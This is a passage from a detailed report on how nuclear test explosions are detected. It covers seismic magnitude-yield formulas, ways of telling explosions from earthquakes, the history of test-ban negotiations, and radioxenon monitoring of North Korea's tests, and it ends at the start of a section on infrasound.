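Many of the best stations are arrays, groups of 5 to 30 seismometers spread over several square kilometres. A distant P-wave reaches all the sensors in nearly the same form, a fraction of a second apart, while noise from wind and traffic differs from one sensor to the next. Analysts shift the records until the wave lines up and then add them together. Adding N records makes the wave N times larger but random noise only √N times larger. Twenty-five sensors improve the signal-to-noise ratio fivefold,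 which is enough to detect an event about 0.7 magnitude units smaller. The real gain is somewhat less because neighbouring sensors share some of their noise. The delays between sensors also show which direction the wave came from.

### From magnitude to yield

To calculate body-wave magnitude, seismologists measure the height of the P-wave at each station, correct it for distance and depth, and average the results. The scale is logarithmic, so each whole unit means a tenfold larger wave. Past nuclear tests supply the link between magnitude and yield. For explosions in the hard rock of eastern Kazakhstan, the National Research Council gives

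m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(Y),

where m is the body-wave magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. The formula applies to well-coupled explosions, in which rock surrounds the bomb closely and takes up the full force of the blast. To find a yield, one turns the formula round:

Y = 10^((m − 4.45) / 0.75).

For magnitude 6.1, the exponent is 1.65 / 0.75 = 2.2, which gives a yield of about 160 kilotons. This agrees with measurements of Soviet tests under a 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons. The largest of those Soviet tests measured about 6.1, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). For an explosion of 500 tonnes, or 0.5 kilotons, the logarithm is −0.30 and the magnitude is about 4.2.

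The constant 4.45 changes with the region, because some regions transmit P-waves better than others:

| Test site | Constant | Yield at magnitude 6.1 | Magnitude of 500 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Kazakhstan; Lop Nor, China | 4.45 | 160 kilotons | 4.2 |
| Novaya Zemlya, Russian Arctic (main site) | 4.30 | 250 kilotons | 4.1 |
| Nevada | 4.05 | 540 kilotons | 3.8 |

Applying the Nevada formula to a lawful Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have given an estimate of more than 500 kilotons. The American and Soviet governments disputed the right formula for years, until they cooperated closely on measurements at their test sites.

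The strength of the waves also depends on the material around the bomb. According to the National Academy of Sciences, matching the magnitude of an explosion in hard rock can take a tenth of the yield or less in clay or water, but ten times the yield or more in soft rock. A 500-tonne bomb in soft rock could look like a 50-tonne bomb in granite. An empty cavity around the bomb also weakens the waves.

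Depth explains the factor of 0.75. Testers usually bury larger bombs deeper to contain them, and a deeper explosion turns less of its energy into seismic waves. If they fired bombs of every size at the same depth, the factor would be 1. For events below magnitude 4, the National Research Council uses 1, assuming that nobody would bury a tiny bomb at the shallow depth that 0.75 implies. This raises the estimated yield at magnitude 3.5 from 54 to 112 tonnes.

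Even after corrections, different stations' magnitude readings for the same event scatter by 0.20 to 0.25 units, according to the geophysicist Evernden and the defence analyst Marsh. With a single station, an error of this size changes the estimated yield by a factor of about two. Averaging 25 stations reduces the random error to about 0.05 units, or about 17 percent of the yield, but does not correct a formula that is wrong for the region.

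### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Each year the Earth has more than 7,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or above and about 60,000 of magnitude 3 or above. A test that mistook 1 percent of the larger group for explosions would produce about 600 false alarms a year, so seismologists combine several tests.

Analysts start with location and depth. Most of Russia has almost no earthquakes, so any tremor there attracts attention. About 70 percent of earthquakes happen under the ocean, where hydrophones could pick up the loud sound of an explosion in the water. Nobody can bury a bomb 10 kilometres down, so a deeper event is almost certainly natural. To measure depth, analysts look for a second P-wave that travelled up from the source and bounced off the surface before travelling to the detector. For an earthquake 20 kilometres deep, this echo arrives roughly six seconds after the first wave.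 Below about magnitude 4.5, the echo is difficult to find without an array. Depth alone cannot distinguish shallow earthquakes, which are common around the Nevada test site, from explosions.

The direction of the ground's first movement also helps distinguish explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward, so the ground first moves up at every station. In an earthquake, it first moves up at some stations and down at others. One clear downward movement can rule out an explosion, but upward movements are weak evidence of one if all the stations are far away. For example, distant stations typically record only upward first movements from earthquakes near Lop Nor. In small events, noise hides the first movement.

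For larger events, seismologists compare body waves with surface waves. When a shallow earthquake and an explosion produce equally strong body waves, the earthquake's surface waves are typically six to eight times larger, a difference of 0.8 to 0.9 magnitude units. This test works well at great distances, but much below magnitude 4 the surface waves are usually too weak to distinguish from background noise. The smallest events that distant stations can identify are about half a magnitude unit larger than the smallest they can detect, which corresponds to a yield three to five times larger.

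At closer range, seismologists compare the strength of P-waves and S-waves at frequencies above about three cycles a second. Explosions make stronger P-waves and weaker S-waves than earthquakes do, and the difference is clearest at high frequencies. The two kinds of wave fade at different rates, so analysts first correct for the distance travelled. With nearby stations and enough records of past events, they have used the ratio of P-waves to S-waves to identify events down to magnitude 3 in many regions, and the National Research Council gives examples for explosions of a few tonnes. The ratio is less useful in regions such as the Middle East, where the rock absorbs S-waves strongly and earthquakes can look more like explosions. A ratio from a single station is also weak evidence, which is one reason the dispute over a tiny event near Lop Nor in June 2020 remains unresolved.

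Two cases show why analysts have to combine several tests. On 16 August 1997 a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 occurred near Novaya Zemlya, and American newspapers reported that it looked like an explosion. The first estimate of its location was poor because the stations used all lay in similar directions. Records from mainland Norway, Finland and Spitsbergen soon put the source under the Kara Sea, well away from the test site, and its ratio of P-waves to S-waves matched those of earthquakes. In March 2003 the methods for distant stations could not identify a magnitude 4.3 event near Lop Nor. Researchers eventually classed it as an earthquake from its P-to-S ratio, a downward first movement at the Chinese station of Urumqi, its depth, some surface-wave measurements and a reconstruction of how the rock had moved.

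None of these tests can separate a nuclear explosion from a single chemical explosion of the same size and depth. Mining companies usually set off many small charges one after another to break up more rock, and the delays leave a recognizable pattern at high frequencies. A single large, deeply buried charge would leave no such pattern.

### Rainier and the Geneva experts

The diplomats who first tried to ban underground tests had almost no evidence about seismic methods. On 19 September 1957 the United States exploded a 1.7-kiloton bomb called Rainier under Nevada, the first underground test that kept all its radioactive products in the rock. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the Atomic Energy Commission announced that seismographs had detected it only within 400 kilometres. After scientists protested, the Commission raised the distance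 to 3,700 kilometres, based on a record from Alaska. That record was doubtful too, because the same chart showed many other signals of about the same size within 24 hours. About ten earthquakes a day produce waves as large as Rainier's.

On 1 July 1958 scientists from eight countries met in Geneva for the Conference of Experts to work out how to police a test ban. The only method they accepted for distinguishing explosions from earthquakes was the first movement of the P-wave. The Western delegates estimated that existing stations could detect and identify 90 percent of events the size of a 20-kiloton explosion, 50 percent at 5 kilotons and 5 percent at one kiloton.

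The number of new stations depended on the smallest explosion the network had to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts, spaced to pick up the sound of tests in the air, and wanted to leave underground tests to existing earthquake stations. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events down to one kiloton would take 650 stations. Sir William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismographs, and ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90 percent of events at five kilotons but only a small share at one kiloton.

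Both sides accepted a network based on Penney's plan. The press reported 170 to 180 posts (N.Z. Press Association, *Geneva Report*), which matches the total of his land posts and ships. According to a CIA account, the experts expected to locate five-kiloton events to within about eight kilometres. The tenth of events that the network could not identify would need inspections. The Soviet Union estimated that there would be 20 such events a year, and the United States estimated 100. The West wanted to inspect every one, while the Soviet Union wanted the right to veto any inspection.

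The agreement lasted only a few months. In October 1958 the United States carried out five more underground tests that produced useful seismic records, and in January 1959 its negotiators said that small explosions were considerably harder to detect than the experts had believed. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, American officials were told that the new data were much more reliable than those from the Rainier test. Soviet scientists did not agree to discuss the data until November.

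According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the two delegations then derived different formulas from the same explosions. For the magnitude M of an explosion of Y kilotons, the Americans proposed M = 3.65 + log Y and the Soviet scientists M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. At one kiloton, these give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. More earthquakes resemble an explosion when its magnitude is smaller, so the Americans counted 25,000 such earthquakes a year and the Soviet scientists eventually 3,000. The Geneva conference had assumed 10,000.

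Much of the gap came from the choice of data. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko discarded readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, where he considered P-waves unreliable, and from two Californian stations with unusually low readings. For one explosion, this raised the average magnitude from 4.8 to 5.1. The American statistician John Tukey accused him of distorting the numbers. The delegations also argued over whether the American seismograph was good enough, and Barth found that no scientist on either side disagreed with his delegation about this.

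The present formula for Nevada gives a magnitude of 4.05 at one kiloton and a factor of 0.75, both closer to the Soviet figures. The comparison is loose because seismologists now define magnitude differently and the 1958 bombs exploded in softer rock than the rock the formula applies to. The closer match also does not justify discarding inconvenient readings. With so few explosions to learn from, each delegation could defend the threshold its government preferred. An American theory that a large cavity could muffle a bomb made agreement even harder, and the 1963 treaty left out underground tests.

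### Vela Uniform and its stations

The U.S. government responded to the dispute by funding research. In January 1959 a scientific panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner met to consider how to improve the Geneva network without adding manned posts (the U.S. State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*). The Defense Department then started Vela Uniform, a programme that paid for new instruments, experiments and university research to improve the detection of underground explosions. Dengler, an earthquake scientist who studied during those years, recalls in *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* (2026) that defence grants supported several of her professors.

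Vela Uniform also paid for the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, about 120 stations in some 60 countries, which the US Coast and Geodetic Survey built in the 1960s. Before then, instruments differed from place to place, and most seismic records were on paper and rarely seen outside the institution that owned them. The new stations all used the same instruments, and researchers anywhere could get copies of the records. They could therefore compare an earthquake in Chile with one in Japan without first correcting for different equipment, which made the network useful well beyond test detection.

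In 1958 seismologists had also lacked underground tests to study. Governments carried out more than 1,500 of them in the three decades after the 1963 treaty. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists had the monitoring capability the United States had demanded in 1963, and that the network proposed in 1958 would have been about ten times better than that. Their judgement is made with hindsight and rests partly on identification methods that nobody had when the diplomats had to decide.

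### Six tests in North Korea

North Korea tested six bombs between 2006 and 2017, while the treaty's monitoring network was still growing. The country has an earthquake above magnitude 4 only once every few years, so the explosions stood out. The station counts below come from the CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* and the Arms Control Association, an American research group. A second set of magnitudes comes from *Monitoring of nuclear tests* by GCSK, Ukraine's monitoring centre. The yields are from a 2018 paper by Yao and colleagues, as reproduced on core-man's seismology web page *North Korea Nuclear Tests*. A dash marks a value that these sources do not list.

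| Date | Magnitude, CTBTO | Magnitude, GCSK | Yield in kilotons | IMS stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 0.48 | 22 seismic |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 7.7 ± 2.0 | 61 seismic |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 13.5 ± 4.1 | 94 seismic, 2 infrasound |
| 6 January 2016 | Similar to 2013 | 5.2 | 11.4 ± 4.4 | – |
| 9 September 2016 | – | 5.3 | 18.0 ± 5.9 | – |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | – | 109.4 ± 48.6 | More than 100 of all types |

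Analysts also located the explosions more precisely over time, to within 880 square kilometres in 2006, 265 in 2009 and 181 in 2013. All three areas were within the treaty's limit for an inspection. The improvement was partly because the second and third tests were larger than the first.

The yields are much less certain. With the hard-rock formula for Kazakhstan, the CTBTO's magnitude of 4.9 for the 2013 test gives 4 kilotons, while the Ukrainian figure of 5.2 gives 10. Yao and colleagues estimated 13.5. Depth probably explains part of the difference, since they estimated that the bomb was 490 metres down, and a test of a few kilotons needs only about 200 metres to contain it. Extra depth weakens the waves, so the formula underestimates the yield. For the 2017 test, the CTBTO first reported magnitude 5.8 and later revised it to 6.1 (CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test*), which raises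 the formula's yield from 63 to 160 kilotons. Yao and colleagues estimated about 60 to 160.

Seismologists had fewer doubts that these were explosions. In 2006 the ratio of P-waves to S-waves at 6 to 8 cycles a second clearly separated the test from nearby earthquakes, although its yield was below a kiloton and seismologists had never recorded a nuclear test in the region. The older comparison of body waves and surface waves worked less well, perhaps because of how deep the bombs were. Only radioactive gas could prove that the explosions were nuclear, and stations did not find it after every test.

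### How small an explosion can they find?

In 2012 the National Research Council estimated what seismologists could detect if nobody tried to muffle the explosion:

| Area and instruments | Smallest magnitude | Yield in hard rock |
|---|---|---|
| Whole world, primary IMS stations | 3.8 | 220 tonnes; 560 where waves travel poorly |
| Europe, Asia and North Africa, primary IMS stations | 3.4 | 90 tonnes; 220 where waves travel poorly |
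| Lop Nor, with other available stations | 2.8 | 20 tonnes |
| Novaya Zemlya, with Nordic arrays | 2.0 to 2.5 | 5 to 15 tonnes |

The worldwide figures assume a 90 percent chance that at least three stations detect the explosion, using the 38 primary stations that were sending data in 2007. The 500 tonnes that Floyd now gives for the whole network corresponds to magnitude 3.75 where waves travel poorly, which is close to the worst case in the first row. That figure is probably too high for most of Europe and Asia.

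Detection thresholds also change from hour to hour. On 9 February 1998 the Norwegian seismology institute NORSAR could have detected an event of magnitude 1.8 at Novaya Zemlya for most of the day, but waves from a distant earthquake raised that limit to 3.1 for about ten minutes. A tester who wanted to stay hidden would also need to go well below the yield that has a 90 percent chance of detection. The National Research Council estimates that cutting the chance to 10 percent would require a yield about two and a half times smaller, or 2 to 6 tonnes at Novaya Zemlya.

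Seismologists can sometimes set an upper limit on the size of a test they did not detect. India said it had carried out two tests of less than a kiloton on 13 May 1998, two days after a much larger one. Stations in the region that had clearly recorded the earlier explosion detected neither test. The National Academy of Sciences concluded that any signal was at least 500 times smaller than the 11 May signal.

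At a former test site, analysts can go lower by matching new signals to old ones. Waves from two explosions in nearly the same place cross the same rock and bounce off the same layers, so their records have almost the same shape even if one is much fainter. A computer slides the old record along the new one and at each position calculates

c = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²),

where x and y are the heights of the old and new records at each moment and the sums run over the whole length of the signal. Identical shapes give 1 whatever their size, while unrelated noise gives values near 0. Because the calculation uses hundreds of points, it can pick out a wave too faint to see by eye. The relative sizes of the two signals also help analysts estimate the new yield if they know the old one.

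Hafemeister (2007), in *Progress in CTBT Monitoring Since its 1999 Senate Defeat*, listed this method among recent advances. Bobrov, Kitov and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of five DPRK tests using seismic data from IMS stations*, compared North Korea's first five tests for the CTBTO. The lowest claimed threshold is from a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, quoted by Liang (2026) in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. It says that records from known test sites may allow detection "down to a few tons" or less. This is plausible because it is similar to the best figures for Novaya Zemlya in the table. But it applies only within a few kilometres of an earlier recorded explosion, so analysts would have no record to match against a test at a new site.

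Machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in labelled examples, may help more with identification. *Implementation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Seismic Events Classification* (2025) compared seven methods on a public American dataset of earthquakes, mine collapses and chemical and nuclear explosions. The best method, which combines the votes of many decision trees, sorted 93.5 percent of events correctly. That figure does not show how small an explosion the method could identify. Some of the seven event classes, such as "felt" and "damaging" earthquakes, differ in their effects on people, and confusing them would not matter to a test-ban inspector. Confusing a nuclear explosion with a chemical one would matter, but the overall percentage counts both mistakes the same way.

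Computers also need examples to learn from, and nuclear explosions are rare outside a few test sites. *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (2025) studies the Pacific Northwest of the United States, where nobody has tested a nuclear bomb. A program trained there can learn to tell local earthquakes from quarry blasts, but analysts would still have to check whether it worked on a small nuclear test in Asia. Dengler guesses that artificial intelligence is one reason the June 2020 event came up again years later, though she offers no evidence. Better software also cannot replace missing stations, because it can analyse only recorded waves.

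## Radioactive gas and dust caught at ground stations

Analysts cannot rule out a chemical explosion from seismic records, so proof that a test was nuclear has to come from fission products in the air. After North Korea's test of September 2017, CTBTO (2017) said that analysts could call the event nuclear only once stations found matching radioactivity. Even then, they may have to rule out civilian plants as the source, because xenon from those plants can closely resemble a bomb's.

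### How a station works

A dust station collects radioactive particles from the air, as American aircraft did over the Pacific in 1949. According to CTBTO's *Radionuclide monitoring*, it draws air through a filter for a day, and the filter keeps more than 85 percent of the particles that reach it. The filter then sits for 24 hours while most of the natural radioactivity from radon decays away, and a detector counts its gamma rays for another 24. Each isotope gives off gamma rays of particular energies, so analysts can recognize it by the peaks at those energies. They look for 88 isotopes, according to the Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA), of which 46 are fission products and 42 are substances that a bomb's neutrons make radioactive.

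Filters can catch very dilute debris because so much air passes through them. *The radionuclide monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organisation* includes the report on one New Zealand sample, drawn from 19,720 cubic metres of air. French equipment on Tahiti draws in 14,000 cubic metres a day and then compresses the filter to about 35 cubic centimetres, according to *Detection of radionuclides in the atmosphere*, from France's atomic energy commission (CEA). The equipment can detect barium-140 at 30 microbecquerels per cubic metre, where one becquerel is one radioactive decay a second. At that level, one barium atom on the whole filter decays about every two and a half seconds.

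Xenon passes through dust filters, so stations equipped for gas have a second machine that pumps air through charcoal to isolate the xenon and removes dust, water vapour and other gases. *North Korean nuclear test of October 9th, 2006* (Stocki, Ungar and colleagues, 2011) describes a French model, SPALAX, which concentrates the xenon by a factor of about three million before counting its gamma rays and X-rays. A Swedish model, SAUNA, counts a decay only when an electron and a gamma ray arrive together. Stray radiation seldom produces both at once, so SAUNA can detect fainter signals. It takes a sample every 12 hours, while SPALAX takes one a day. Stations can now detect xenon-133 at roughly 0.1 millibecquerels per cubic metre, which is about 65 atoms in each cubic metre of air.

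### Four kinds of xenon

Four xenon isotopes last long enough to reach a station but decay too quickly to build up in the atmosphere. Krypton-85, another fission gas, makes a poorer signal, partly because fission produces about a twentieth as much of it, according to Auer's description of the xenon stations. The table shows how much of each xenon isotope remains, not counting the xenon added by decaying iodine. The letter m marks a nucleus that holds extra energy and releases it later.

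| Isotope | Half-life | Left after 7 days | Left after 55 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-131m | 11.84 days | 66 percent | 4 percent |
| Xenon-133 | 5.24 days | 40 percent | One part in 1,400 |
| Xenon-133m | 2.20 days | 11 percent | One part in 34 million |
| Xenon-135 | 9.14 hours | One part in 340,000 | None |

For xenon-133, 55 days is about 10.5 half-lives, so about 1/2^10.5, or one part in 1,400, remains. Xenon-135 goes through 144 half-lives in that time, and even a large bomb makes too few atoms of it for any to remain.

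As with the dust of 1949, the proportions of isotopes can show whether they came from a bomb or a reactor, because short-lived isotopes account for more of the radioactivity just after an explosion than in a reactor that has run for months. This difference alone makes the initial ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 about 14 times higher after an explosion than in a reactor. The ratio in reactor releases is lower still because xenon-135 absorbs neutrons and much of it decays inside the fuel before any gas leaks out. The ratio after an underground explosion may be ten thousand times higher than in a reactor release, according to *A Method for Identification and Assessment of Radioxenon Plumes*.

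Plants that make medical isotopes make this difference harder to see. Their operators put uranium in a reactor for only three or four days and process it within 24 hours, according to *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017). Dissolving the uranium to extract molybdenum-99, which hospitals use for scans, also releases xenon. After such a short time in the reactor, xenon-133 is still well below its steady level, so the mixture looks more like a bomb's. Some plants release gas with ratios that analysts cannot tell from an explosion's, according to *Will 37Ar emissions from light water power reactors become an obstacle* (2020).

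To separate the sources reliably, analysts compare several ratios at once, which takes three or four isotopes in the same sample. *Source localisation and its uncertainty quantification after the third DPRK nuclear test* (De Meutter, Camps and colleagues, 2018) reports that the treaty's stations rarely, if ever, measure all four together. After eight weeks, only xenon-131m and xenon-133 are left. Analysts can use these two to date the fission because xenon-131m forms slowly from iodine-131. Its ratio to xenon-133 stays below 0.01 for the first two weeks after an explosion and reaches roughly 0.2 after seven. But gas from a reactor that shut down about six weeks earlier can have the same ratio, so by then the date is good evidence only if it matches a known explosion.

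### The civilian background

*A Method for Identification and Assessment of Radioxenon Plumes* reports that a power reactor in Europe or North America releases between 10⁷ and 10¹¹ becquerels of xenon-133 a day, while an isotope plant can release 10¹⁵ within hours. If all of the world's 400 or so power reactors released xenon-133 at the top of that range, their daily total would be about a twenty-fifth of that isotope plant's release. A few isotope plants therefore account for much of the background. Goodwin, Britton and Davies list such plants in Belgium, South Africa, Australia, Argentina and China, among other countries, in *A Consideration of Radioxenon Detections Around the Korean Peninsula*.

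The station at Takasaki in Japan is about 1,000 kilometres from North Korea's test site. In 2015, a year without a North Korean test, its median reading for xenon-133 was 0.15 millibecquerels per cubic metre, and 95 percent of readings were below 0.55. But De Meutter, Camps and colleagues (2017) report in *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test using long-range atmospheric transport* that the level passed 1 millibecquerel six times, and that they could link none of these occasions to North Korea. Analysts have to check many such unusual readings. According to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Summary of activities in 2023*, Belgium's national data centre reviewed 463 dust measurements that year and picked out six xenon samples with abnormal levels or ratios. None of the dust measurements clearly pointed to a nuclear explosion.

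The Fukushima accident of March 2011 briefly overwhelmed the background from the isotope plants. The damaged reactors released on the order of 10¹⁹ becquerels of xenon-133, roughly what a one-megaton explosion would make. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) found that by early April the gas had spread almost evenly across the northern hemisphere. Xenon-133 takes about 52 days to decay to a thousandth of its original amount, so the xenon stations could easily have missed a small underground test that spring.

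Isotope producers can cut their emissions by holding the gas on charcoal until most of it has decayed. Monitoring specialists have asked them to stay below about 5 × 10⁹ becquerels a day. The Canadian plant at Chalk River typically released about 14 × 10¹² becquerels a week in the autumn of 2006, so it would have had to hold its gas for about 45 days to reach that level. Traps also help at power stations. In *Radioxenon Releases from A Nuclear Power Plant*, Ringbom, Axelsson and colleagues traced three years of releases from the Forsmark plant in Sweden to the performance of its xenon traps, leaking fuel, and reactors starting up or shutting down. Producers are unlikely to give up fission because, according to *Medical Radioisotopes* (2026), it is still the main source of the xenon-133 that doctors use, and accelerators offer no practical alternative.

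Argon-37 might avoid the problem of background xenon. Neutrons from an underground explosion make it from calcium in the rock. Its half-life is 35 days, so about a third of it would remain after 55 days. Planners intend to measure it during on-site inspections. *Will 37Ar emissions from light water power reactors become an obstacle* advises against adding it to the worldwide network until researchers know how much of it reactors and other sources release.

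More sensitive xenon machines could also help by catching the rarer isotopes more often. The CTBTO has accepted one of the newer models, Xenon International, for its stations. The manufacturer, Teledyne Brown Engineering, gives the machine's data availability as 97 percent on its page *Xenon International*. That figure measures reliability, not whether the machine can find all four isotopes in one sample. The network has grown slowly. Goodwin and colleagues counted 25 certified xenon systems in 2020, and there were 26 at the end of 2025.

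### Tracing the wind backwards

To find where a sample came from, meteorologists feed recorded winds into a computer model and follow imaginary particles backwards from the station. This gives a dilution factor F for every place on the map, and the concentration at the station is

C = S × F,

where S is the amount of gas released. For gas travelling from North Korea's test site to Takasaki, Goodwin and colleagues use an average F of 10⁻¹⁵ per cubic metre. A release of 10¹² becquerels would therefore produce a reading of 1 millibecquerel per cubic metre, and the station could just detect a release of about 10¹¹. A one-kiloton explosion makes roughly 10¹⁶ becquerels of xenon-133, so even one part in 100,000 could be enough if it escaped at once. If the gas took 55 days to escape, more than 1 percent would have to get out.

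With several samples, the computer finds, for each box on the map, the pattern of releases that best reproduces all the readings. It then scores the remaining mismatch, for example by adding up the squared differences between measured and calculated concentrations. Boxes with low scores are possible sources. Readings of zero also help, because they count against any place whose gas should have reached the station that recorded them.

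The weather records contain errors too, so De Meutter and colleagues ran the calculation with 51 equally plausible versions of the weather. They treated a place as a likely source only if at least 95 percent of the versions agreed. Each box in their model covers half a degree of latitude and longitude, or about 2,300 square kilometres at the test site. That is more than twice the area the treaty allows inspectors to search, so the model is too coarse to direct an inspection even if it picks the right box. Analysts take the location from the seismic data and use the winds to check whether gas from there could have reached the station.

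### Six North Korean tests

When North Korea first tested a bomb, on 9 October 2006, only ten of the planned 40 xenon stations existed, and none was near the country. Dust stations in Japan and Alaska found nothing. The CTBTO's scientists calculated that xenon would reach Yellowknife, in northern Canada, on 22 October and peak there on the 23rd and 27th. The station recorded raised xenon-133 on the 21st and 25th and somewhat less in between. Both peaks came two days earlier than calculated, but they were four days apart, as predicted.

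Chalk River, 2,900 kilometres from Yellowknife, was the obvious alternative source, since its gas had probably caused an earlier rise in Yellowknife's readings in March 2005. Stocki and colleagues found that the plant's weekly releases up to 21 October 2006 ranged from 5 to 44 × 10¹² becquerels, far below its largest. They also found that the winds did not fit a release from Chalk River and fitted one from the test site much better. This conclusion relies on winds and plant records because the station reported only xenon-133, which left no isotope ratio to examine.

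A Swedish team collected five air samples in South Korea, near the border with the North, between 11 and 14 October and took them to Stockholm for analysis. *Measurements of radioxenon in ground level air in South Korea* reports that the xenon strongly indicated a nuclear test, and calls this the only independent confirmation that the explosion was not chemical. The team then installed a machine at the same place and measured the normal local background from November to February for comparison with later readings.

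North Korea's second test, in May 2009, had a much larger yield than the first, but no station found xenon from it. Rock can trap the gas, and a larger explosion can squeeze the rock around its cavity into a tighter seal. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test* notes that American supporters of the treaty could argue that the seismic signals would have led to calls for an inspection, while opponents could argue that only radioactive material proves a nuclear explosion. The CTBTO considers the seismic evidence from each of the first three tests strong enough to justify an inspection if the treaty were in force.

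The best radioactive evidence came after the third test, on 12 February 2013. For three weeks, the stations in and around Japan found nothing unusual, according to JAEA's *Detection of radionuclides from the third nuclear test ban by North Korea*. Then, 55 days after the explosion, Takasaki recorded two xenon isotopes together. Japan's national office for the treaty published the readings in *高崎IMS希ガス観測所における通常濃度を超える放射性キセノンの検出* (2013) ("Detection of radioactive xenon above normal concentrations at the Takasaki IMS noble gas station"):

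| Start of 12-hour sample, Japan time | Xenon-133, mBq/m³ | Xenon-131m, mBq/m³ | Ratio of 131m to 133 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April, 03:54 | 2.08 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 8 April, 15:54 | 3.05 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| 9 April, 03:54 | 1.87 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 9 April, 15:54 | 0.72 | Not detected | – |

Xenon-133 at Takasaki normally stayed below 0.64 millibecquerels but had exceeded that level before. The xenon-131m reading was the highest in 15 months. The ratios of xenon-131m to xenon-133 are close to the 0.2 expected about seven weeks after an explosion, and CTBTO (2013) concluded that the fission had happened more than 50 days earlier. A station at Ussuriysk, in Russia's far east, found lower xenon levels on 12 and 13 April.

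A reactor could in principle have produced the same mixture, and the CTBTO's radionuclide expert Mika Nikkinen said at the time that his colleagues were still ruling out other sources. Goodwin and colleagues found that the plume from North Korea's reactor complex at Yongbyon can merge with the test site's before reaching Takasaki, which makes the two sources especially hard to tell apart. But Yongbyon's plutonium-producing reactor had been idle since 2007 and did not restart until later in 2013, so it could not have supplied fresh xenon that April.

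In a 2018 paper, De Meutter and colleagues compared wind patterns with 57 readings from four stations to find where the gas could have come from. Two areas fitted, one around the test site and the other near the border between China and Mongolia. The border area fitted better when they gave faint readings more weight, and the test site fitted better when they gave them less. Gas from civilian sources affects faint readings most, so they attributed the border area's fit at least partly to this background. The test site was the best fit for xenon-131m. The evidence favours the test site, although the result depends on giving most weight to the samples that first raised suspicion.

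The studies also differ on how the gas got out. According to *Radioxenon detections in the CTBT International Monitoring System*, explaining all the readings requires more than one release, each with about 7 × 10¹¹ becquerels of xenon-131m, which would be 1 to 10 percent of the xenon from a ten-kiloton explosion. De Meutter and colleagues set most of the faint readings to zero and found one clear release between 4 and 7 April. North Korean workers may have opened a tunnel, or low air pressure may have drawn the gas out of the ground. The ratios did not reveal whether the bomb used uranium or plutonium.

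The evidence for the fourth test, on 6 January 2016, is weaker. Six weeks later, five consecutive samples at Takasaki contained raised xenon-133 but no xenon-131m. De Meutter and colleagues calculated in 2017 that a release from the test site would have produced at most 0.24 millibecquerels of xenon-131m, just too little for the station to detect. The lack of xenon-131m is therefore consistent with a release from the test site, but without it analysts cannot use the ratio of the two isotopes to date the gas. The possible sources lay in a band running from North Korea north-west through China and into Russia. The researchers knew of no civilian plant in that band that could have released enough gas, yet in 2018 they still considered a civilian source possible. The CTBTO found no prompt release after either of the 2016 tests, and only the February detections could have come from a delayed release.

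After the sixth and largest test, on 3 September 2017, South Korea's nuclear safety commission first reported 0.43 millibecquerels of xenon-133 per cubic metre, according to The Korea Post. That would have been within the ordinary range at Takasaki in 2015. The Japan Times (2017) reported that the commission later attributed the gas to the test after detecting it nine times at a station on land and four times with mobile equipment off the east coast. According to the Associated Press' *The Latest* (2017), the commission could not tell whether the bomb was a hydrogen bomb, as North Korea claimed, and had not found the other isotopes it needed to identify the type.

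Repeated readings so soon after the explosion make the commission's conclusion plausible, but one isotope at this level is weak evidence. If the air had diluted the gas as much as it does on the way to Takasaki, 0.43 millibecquerels would mean that less than a millionth of the xenon from a 100-kiloton bomb had leaked. The CTBTO also looked for traces in dust, and Kalinowski, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of IMS radionuclide station and laboratory measurements*, describe sending three samples from Ussuriysk to specialist laboratories.

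### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

While analysts were studying the September test, stations across Europe began to detect a different fission product, ruthenium-106. In late September and early October 2017, concentrations in Romania exceeded 100 millibecquerels per cubic metre. Ruthenium-106 has a half-life of about a year and is almost absent from ordinary air, so someone had undoubtedly released it.

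The stations found hardly any other fission products. A bomb or a damaged reactor would also have released iodine, caesium and many others, so investigators suspected sites that separate ruthenium from spent nuclear fuel. France's radiation safety institute, IRSN, traced the winds back and estimated that 100 to 300 trillion becquerels escaped, most probably between the Volga and the Urals. That is about 15 to 45 times the amount of xenon-133 that De Meutter and colleagues estimated for the 2016 release in North Korea.

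Mayak, Russia's main plant for reprocessing spent fuel, is in the southern Urals. Russia's weather service reported high ruthenium levels nearby, but the state nuclear company Rosatom denied that any of its plants was responsible. Russian officials suggested that the ruthenium came from a satellite that had burned up in the atmosphere, and Russia has not acknowledged a release at Mayak. As in 1949, investigators could use the winds to trace the source only to a broad region, and they singled out one plant because they knew what was there.

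## Sound in the air and sea, and flashes seen from orbit

Wind may take weeks to carry fission products to a station. Sound from an explosion travels 1,000 kilometres in about 50 minutes through the air and 11 minutes through the sea, and light reaches a satellite in under a second. Sound cannot prove that an explosion was nuclear, but a nuclear explosion in the air gives off a flash that hardly anything else resembles.

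### How low sound crosses the sky

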